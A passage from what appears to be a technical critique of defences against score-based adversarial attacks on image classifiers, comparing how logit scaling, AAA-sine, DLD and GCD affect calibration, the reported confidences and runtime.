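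Expected calibration error is the usual measure of this problem. It groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averages the differences. On CIFAR-10, the undefended ResNet-18 had a calibration error of 0.027. Logit scaling raised it to 0.040 with the narrow range and 0.045 with the wide one, while AAA-sine lowered it to 0.022.

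The wide range's calibration error of 0.045 is the same as that of a model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, because the network is right on 95.5% of the pictures. With multipliers up to 1,000, the reported probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they give the user little information beyond the label. The paper also reports that the wide range moves the probabilities by an average Euclidean distance of only 0.027. This makes the defence look harmless, but the average is low because the network was already almost certain about most pictures.

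DLD can give nearly identical pictures very different confidences. If only two classes matter, a true logit margin of 5.0 means a confidence of 99.3%, but DLD returns 57%. At a margin of 4.9, it returns 99.5%. Fu and colleagues show that DLD never changes the margin by more than $\tau$, but a change of 6 in the margin can multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about 400.

GCD changed the probabilities more than any other defence in its own paper's comparison on ImageNet. The absolute changes added up to 0.58 per picture on average, compared with 0.33 for logit scaling, 0.28 for AAA-sine and 0.11 for input noise, so GCD moved an average of 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others. The 0.58 exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after solving for them. GCD also adds about 15% to the time the model takes to answer.

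If users need only the label, a model's owner could return the label alone, which requires no special method and stops every search that relies on scores. Changing the scores is therefore worthwhile only when users need the confidences, and it can mislead those same users. AAA-sine did best on calibration, but the alternating search defeated it on four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 images.
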